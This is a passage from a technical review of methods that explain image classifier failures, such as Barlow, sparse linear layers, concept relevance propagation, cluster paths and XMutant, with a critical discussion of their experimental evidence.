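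Participants in some groups could also change a concept's value and see whether the model's answer changed, which let them test an explanation instead of just judging whether it sounded right. The doctors made 93 such changes, and 14 of them altered the model's diagnosis. Doctors who also had heatmaps made only 11 of the 93. Only seven doctors made any changes, so one or two individuals could easily account for this difference, but it would be worth checking whether heatmaps make people less inclined to test the concepts.

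When an explanation contains both a concept and a heatmap, doubting one part can make people doubt the other. *LLEXICORP* (2025) describes a network's concepts in words and highlights where they occur. In its survey, only 61% of responses agreed with the highlighted areas. Where respondents agreed with both the visual pattern and the highlighted area, 89% also found the explanation useful. *LLEXICORP* concludes that poor localisation limits people's trust in the whole explanation, but people who are generally inclined to agree would produce a similar pattern.

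*ConEx* (2026) tests whether people can recognise a concept in the first place. Participants in its user study match a highlighted concept to one of five candidates and describe it in a word or two. Someone can pass this test without knowing whether the concept caused an error. A similar test would still be useful for heatmap clusters, because people need to agree on what the images in a cluster have in common before an engineer can compare it with a feature map's explanation of the same failures.

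## Methods that combine heatmaps with interpretable features

The practitioners in the bird study combined heatmaps and feature names themselves. Some methods provide both together, so that the heatmap shows where a feature occurs and the feature identifies what the heatmap has marked. SEDE similarly turned heatmap clusters into rules about head angles, but it needed a simulator. Other methods work on ordinary images and take their features from a trained network. In their published tests, combining heatmaps with features revealed patterns that a heatmap of the failing image would miss, such as an object part that isn't in the picture. But learned features come without names, and researchers have seldom tested the names that people or language models give them.

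### Object parts missing from the picture

Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, present Barlow, a tool that looks for visual features whose presence or absence goes with a high error rate. It takes these features from a second, "robust" network, whose training solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_2\le\rho} \ell\bigl(h_\theta(x'),y\bigr)\Bigr]$$

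For each image $x$ with label $y$, the inner part finds the altered image $x'$, within a distance $\rho$ of the original, that gives the largest loss $\ell$. Training then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce that loss. Singla and colleagues chose a network trained this way because people find its features easier to recognise. The features are the numbers in the layer just before the class scores, and a ResNet50 has 2,048 of them.

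Barlow analyses one class at a time. It collects either all images that truly belong to the class, to study what the failing network misses, or all images that the network assigns to the class, to study false alarms. It keeps the 20 features with the most mutual information with failure, then fits a decision tree with at most three levels to predict which images the network gets wrong. Each leaf of the tree is a group of images, much like a cell in a feature map, except that Barlow chooses the axes and boundaries based on the errors. In the main tests, a group counted as a failure mode if its error rate was more than 10 percentage points above the rate for the class and it contained more than a fifth of the class's errors.

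The table shows some groups that Barlow found for an ordinary ResNet50, using single-split trees and ImageNet's training images. The researchers named the features. The last column can be calculated from the three before it.

| Class | Feature that defines the group | Error rate, whole class | Error rate, group | Share of the class's errors | Share of the class's images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
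| Purse | No buckle | 31% | 42% | 64% | 47% |
| Monastery | No greenery | 39% | 63% | 35% | 22% |
| Tiger cat | No close-up of the face | 50% | 88% | 45% | 25% |
| Baseball | No stitch pattern | 11% | 30% | 97% | 34% |
| Maillot (a swimsuit) | Water | 66% | 76% | 48% | 42% |

In four of these five groups, the errors are associated with a missing feature. A heatmap of a misclassified purse cannot highlight a buckle that isn't there, just as a heatmap with a black baseline cannot highlight a gap in a digit. Barlow avoids this problem by drawing its heatmaps on other images, the six in which the feature is strongest, to mark where the feature is active. If the location is still ambiguous, a "feature attack" alters the image to make the feature as strong as possible. For one feature, the heatmaps highlighted a monkey's body, tail and face in different photographs, but the attack exaggerated the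 limbs and tail.

These heatmaps explain the feature, not the error. When the failing network is not the robust one, the features describe the images, and the failing network may not compute them. Barlow's groups, like the cells of a digit map, then show where failures occur but not what the network used. In the tests, Barlow did better when examining the robust network itself. With single-split trees based on true labels, it found a qualifying group for 98% of the robust network's classes, compared with 60% for the ordinary network.

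The groups are unlikely to be statistical flukes. The 11-point increase for purses is based on about 600 images, too many for chance to explain it, even as the largest increase among 2,048 features. But the network still classifies 58% of the purses in that group correctly, and the missing buckle may be correlated with some other property, such as soft fabric. Singla and colleagues describe the link between features and failures as correlational.

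They also tested Barlow with 14 machine learning practitioners at Microsoft, in one-hour sessions. Each examined two classes, the first with features that crowd workers had found easy to describe. All 14 could describe the features for at least one class, and ten could for both. The other four struggled when a feature seemed to mix two things, such as sky and wires, or when they couldn't see how its strength related to the picture. Several noticed suspicious patterns, and one remarked that the feature behind some seat-belt errors looked like a hair detector.

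Practitioners most often suggested collecting more training images to fix a failure group. Nobody carried out these repairs during the study, so the sessions show only that practitioners found the groups suggestive, and whether the groups would lead to a better network remains untested. The practitioners also saw no randomly chosen features, which they might have found suggestive too.

### Switching off a single feature

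A stronger test of a feature is to change it inside the network and see whether the error disappears. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, made this practical by simplifying the last layer of a classifier. That layer computes a score for each class $c$ as a weighted sum of the features $z_j$:

$$s_c = b_c + \sum_j W_{cj} z_j$$

In a standard ResNet50, all 2,048 features can count towards every class. Wong and his co-authors fitted new weights with a penalty known as the elastic net, which for a vector of weights $\beta$ is

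$$\lambda\Bigl[\tfrac{1-\alpha}{2}\lVert\beta\rVert_2^2+\alpha\lVert\beta\rVert_1\Bigr]$$

The second term pushes many weights to exactly zero. The resulting "sparse" layer needs only 20 to 30 features per class, and accuracy on ImageNet falls from 74.0% to 72.2%. To show what a feature responds to, the researchers used LIME to mark the image patches that activate it. They also used synthetic images that activate it strongly.

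The simplification matters because a short list of important features can be misleading about the original network. The original layer's accuracy fell to 58.5% when it could use only its ten most important features per class, but it still reached 55.2% with everything except those ten, so many features are evidently redundant. The sparse layer's accuracy was 69.8% with only its top ten features and dropped to 10.8% without them.

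People also understood the sparse layer better. Annotators saw five of the features that a layer used for an unnamed class, then guessed which of three photographs the network would score highest for that class. They guessed correctly 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the original layer, compared with 33% expected by chance.

For over 30% of the sparse layer's errors on ImageNet, setting one feature to zero corrected the prediction. This is direct evidence about the network, because the researchers changed a quantity that it uses and the output changed. It doesn't show that the feature was the only cause. If $w$ is the wrong class and $t$ the true one, removing feature $j$ reduces the wrong class's lead by

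$$(W_{wj} - W_{tj})\,z_j$$

Removing a feature corrects the error whenever its contribution to the wrong class's lead over the true class is larger than the lead itself. Suppose the lead is 0.5 and three features contribute 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 to it, while others reduce it. Removing any one of the three would correct the error, so each could appear to be the cause. Removing the same feature for all images might also make some correct predictions wrong.

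Wong and colleagues then checked whether people could see the feature behind the error in the image. Annotators looked at misclassified images, without their labels, next to synthetic images of the top feature for the wrong class and the top feature for the true class. They judged that the wrong class's feature was present in 71% of the images, and that it matched the image better than the true class's feature in 60%. When the researchers substituted a random feature, these figures dropped to 17% and 11%. Because of this control, the result is stronger evidence that people recognise something specific to the error than the 2023 questionnaires were. However, the result applies to networks with a sparse layer, and the original network may make some of the same errors for other reasons.

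### Splitting a heatmap by concept

Concept relevance propagation (CRP; Achtibat et al., 2023) connects the two levels more directly by dividing a heatmap into parts. In ordinary LRP, relevance flows from the output to the pixels through every neuron. CRP instead selects certain neurons in a layer, such as those that detect one pattern at different positions, and sets the relevance of the layer's other neurons to zero. It then propagates the remaining relevance down to the pixels.

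Suppose a network misclassifies a 5, giving the wrong class a score of 0.9. Of this, 0.6 passes through neurons that respond to closed loops and 0.3 through neurons that respond to thick strokes. CRP then produces one heatmap for loops, whose attributions add up to 0.6, and another for thickness, whose attributions add up to 0.3. The two heatmaps add up to the ordinary one because relevance passes down from each neuron in fixed proportions. An engineer could use the separate heatmaps to distinguish two 5s whose ordinary heatmaps look alike but whose errors have different causes.

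Grouping images by these totals could also work better than grouping them by their heatmaps. If each image is represented by a short list of relevances, such as (0.6, 0.3), a loop sitting slightly higher in one digit than in another no longer makes the two less similar. In the six-pixel model, summing each heatmap before comparing it had the same effect. But this only works if each set of neurons responds to one recognisable pattern. A feature that mixes sky with wires would produce a heatmap as hard to interpret as the original.

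*Cluster Paths* (Kroeger and Bindschaedler, 2025) groups CRP with CRAFT as methods that extract concepts or prototypes from a network's hidden layers. CRAFT combines concepts with heatmaps, which helped people predict the outputs of a husky classifier but not those of a fox classifier that was often wrong. Tests of CRP should therefore also include cases that the network gets wrong.

### Following images through the layers

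Kroeger and Bindschaedler's own method groups images by how the network processes them. It uses k-means to cluster the activations of many training images at each of several layers. An image's cluster path is the list of clusters it falls into, such as 2→5→1, and a person looks for what the images on a path have in common. HUDD also groups images by what happens in inner layers, but it uses relevance instead of activations and picks a single layer.

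In one experiment, Kroeger and Bindschaedler trained a small network to tell cats from dogs after adding a red square to most of the cats and a blue one to most of the dogs. When they randomised the colours, accuracy fell from 96.5% to 54%, so the network depended on the squares. Almost all the images on one path had a blue square (4,576 of 4,578), and almost all those on another had a red one (4,567 of 4,572). In heatmaps from four attribution methods, almost all the attribution for red and blue squares fell inside the square.

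The two levels therefore agreed about a planted cause. The heatmaps located the square in each image, and the paths separated the images by the square's colour. Clustering the heatmaps by Euclidean distance would probably have failed, even though the cue is small and local, because each square was at a random position.

In a second experiment, a network sorted photographs of celebrities by hair colour. To measure faithfulness, Kroeger and Bindschaedler trained a separate classifier to predict the network's answer from the path alone. It matched the network 81% of the time with five clusters in the last layer and about 90% with 15. Much of this agreement is expected, because the last layer's clusters come from the network's own class scores, and those clusters alone gave 71% agreement.

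Kroeger and Bindschaedler also compared their method with pixel attributions on four randomly chosen faces. The heatmaps generally highlighted the hair in the two faces that the network classified correctly, but highlighted eyes, noses and mouths in the two it misclassified. The researchers conclude that heatmaps show which parts of an image a network uses, while paths show what concepts it has learned. Four faces are too few to support a general claim about errors. The comparison also shows the heatmaps for each face but not its path, so a reader can't check whether the two explanations are consistent.

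The paths do suggest some causes of error. One path contained mainly women with dark blond hair against warm backgrounds, along with several brown-haired people whom the network had classified as blond. Kroeger and Bindschaedler think the background colour and gender probably misled the network. This is plausible, but they did not test it by recolouring the backgrounds. In a smaller path, four of the eight images counted as errors, but the hair was such a light brown that the labels may have been wrong.

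### Using heatmaps to find new failures

Attributions can also guide changes to the meaningful parts of an input. *XMutant* (Chen, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to digits, film reviews and simulated driving. The tool starts from an input that the network handles correctly and changes it step by step until the network fails. DeepJanus, which generated some of the digits in the 2023 comparison, does the same with random changes.

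Like DeepHyperion, XMutant changes a digit by moving the control points of its curves. To choose a point, it computes a heatmap $H$ and assigns each pixel $p$ to a control point $q_k$. From the pixels assigned to each point, it calculates a weight and a target:

$$w_k=\sum_{p}\frac{H(p)}{\max(1,\lVert p-q_k\rVert)},\qquad c_k=\frac{\sum_p H(p)\,p}{\sum_p H(p)}$$

A control point has a large weight, and so a higher chance of selection, if the attributions close to it are high. XMutant moves the selected point towards its target $c_k$, the centre of the highlighted area around the point, and runs the network again.

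The next table gives the share of digits that the network had misclassified after a given number of steps. All the heatmaps come from Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM.

| Steps | Random point and direction (DeepJanus) | Heatmap chooses the point only | Heatmap chooses the point and direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6% | 7% | 36% |
| 500 | 43% | 54% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 77% | 99% |

The headline figure of up to 125% more failures compares 97% for XMutant with 43% for DeepJanus at half the maximum number of steps. By the end, the advantage had shrunk to about 41% because DeepJanus had caught up on many of the digits. Chen and colleagues also report up to 208% more failures for film reviews, where XMutant changes words instead of curves, and up to 27% more for driving.

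Most of the improvement on digits comes from the direction of the changes rather than the choice of stroke, which makes it harder to tell how much the attributions contributed. Random moves partly cancel out, while repeated moves towards a target add up, so almost any consistent target might beat DeepJanus. The experiments do not include a control that runs XMutant with heatmaps from an untrained network, which would show whether XMutant's performance depends on information about the classifier or only on the digit's shape.

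Some of the failures that XMutant finds are not real errors. Ten people who looked at a sample of the misclassified images recognised about 90% as digits, but only about 70% as the intended digit. In the remaining cases, the network's answer may have been as reasonable as the intended one. DeepJanus did worse on both measures, so XMutant's lead does not come from distorting the digits more.

XMutant doesn't show why the network fails on the digits it finds. An engineer would still have to group the new failures and work out what they have in common.

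### Naming what the network has learned

DeepTheia, the tool from Zohdinasab's thesis, extracts the axes of a feature map automatically and explores the map with diffusion, which generates images by removing noise step by step. Zohdinasab and her co-authors argue that relying on experts limits where engineers can use feature maps. DeepTheia removes this limit, but an engineer who finds that failures cluster at one end of an automatically extracted axis must still look at the images and name what the axis measures.

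People often disagree about such names. In a crowd study of Barlow, 312 workers gave 5,971 answers about 1,200 features. Most found the task manageable, and average ratings for ease and confidence were above the midpoint for over 800 features. Workers chose heatmaps as the most useful aid in 43% of the answers, feature attacks in 18%, and both in 32%. Singla and colleagues list one feature for images classified as scuba divers as easy, but five workers' descriptions of it included "tube or human", "glowing faces" and "square face".

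Singla and colleagues measured agreement between workers by converting each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and averaging the cosine similarity between different workers' descriptions. They published the scores for five features that workers found easy to describe and five that they found difficult. For short descriptions, the easy features average 0.24 and the difficult ones 0.21. For longer descriptions, both average 0.42. Ten features are too few to be conclusive, but the scores suggest that workers can find a feature easy to describe and still describe it differently from one another.

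Language models can produce names much faster. Kroeger and Bindschaedler applied cluster paths to a larger image classifier, in which 150,000 photographs followed 28,712 different paths. They then asked gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that accepts images, to label groups of photographs whose paths differed at only one layer, using one to three words per group. It labelled one group "Clear-sky backdrop" and another "Cloudy backgrounds", but some other labels, such as "forms", "shapes" and "light", are too broad to help an engineer.

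Kroeger and Bindschaedler compared the labels with the photographs and concluded that the labels matched human perception. They didn't check the labels against the classifier, for example by replacing a clear sky with clouds and seeing whether the photograph moved to the other cluster. They also told the model to name the one visual motif that most clearly distinguished each cluster, without the option to answer that there was none, so it might have labeled random groups of photographs just as confidently. The clusters included correctly classified photographs as well as misclassified ones, so even an accurate label would not identify a cause of failure.

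De Vita, Humbatova and Tonella (2025) write that grouping inputs by the features that make a network fail is largely unexplored. Their tool, TopoMap, maps the space of possible inputs without using the network's internals.

A feature's name is more trustworthy if people can use it to predict correctly what happens when the input changes. Wong and his co-authors tested some names this way. Annotators had described one feature as a chain-link fence and another as water. When the researchers edited these patterns into unrelated photographs, the network with the sparse layer classified the results as a ballplayer and a snorkel, respectively. They chose these examples by hand, so the edits show that some names were right but not how many.

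Their test on text was more systematic. They examined a classifier of toxic comments that other researchers had retrained to stop treating words for religions and other identities as signs of toxicity. The features of its sparse layer suggested that it now treated such words as evidence that a comment was harmless. To check this, Wong and his co-authors added the word "christianity" to comments that the classifier had correctly labelled toxic. This changed the label to non-toxic for 74% of the comments with the sparse layer and 62% with the original layer, so the interpretation also applied to the original network. Singla and colleagues propose similar tests as future work for Barlow. An obvious first test would be to add a buckle to an image of a misclassified purse.
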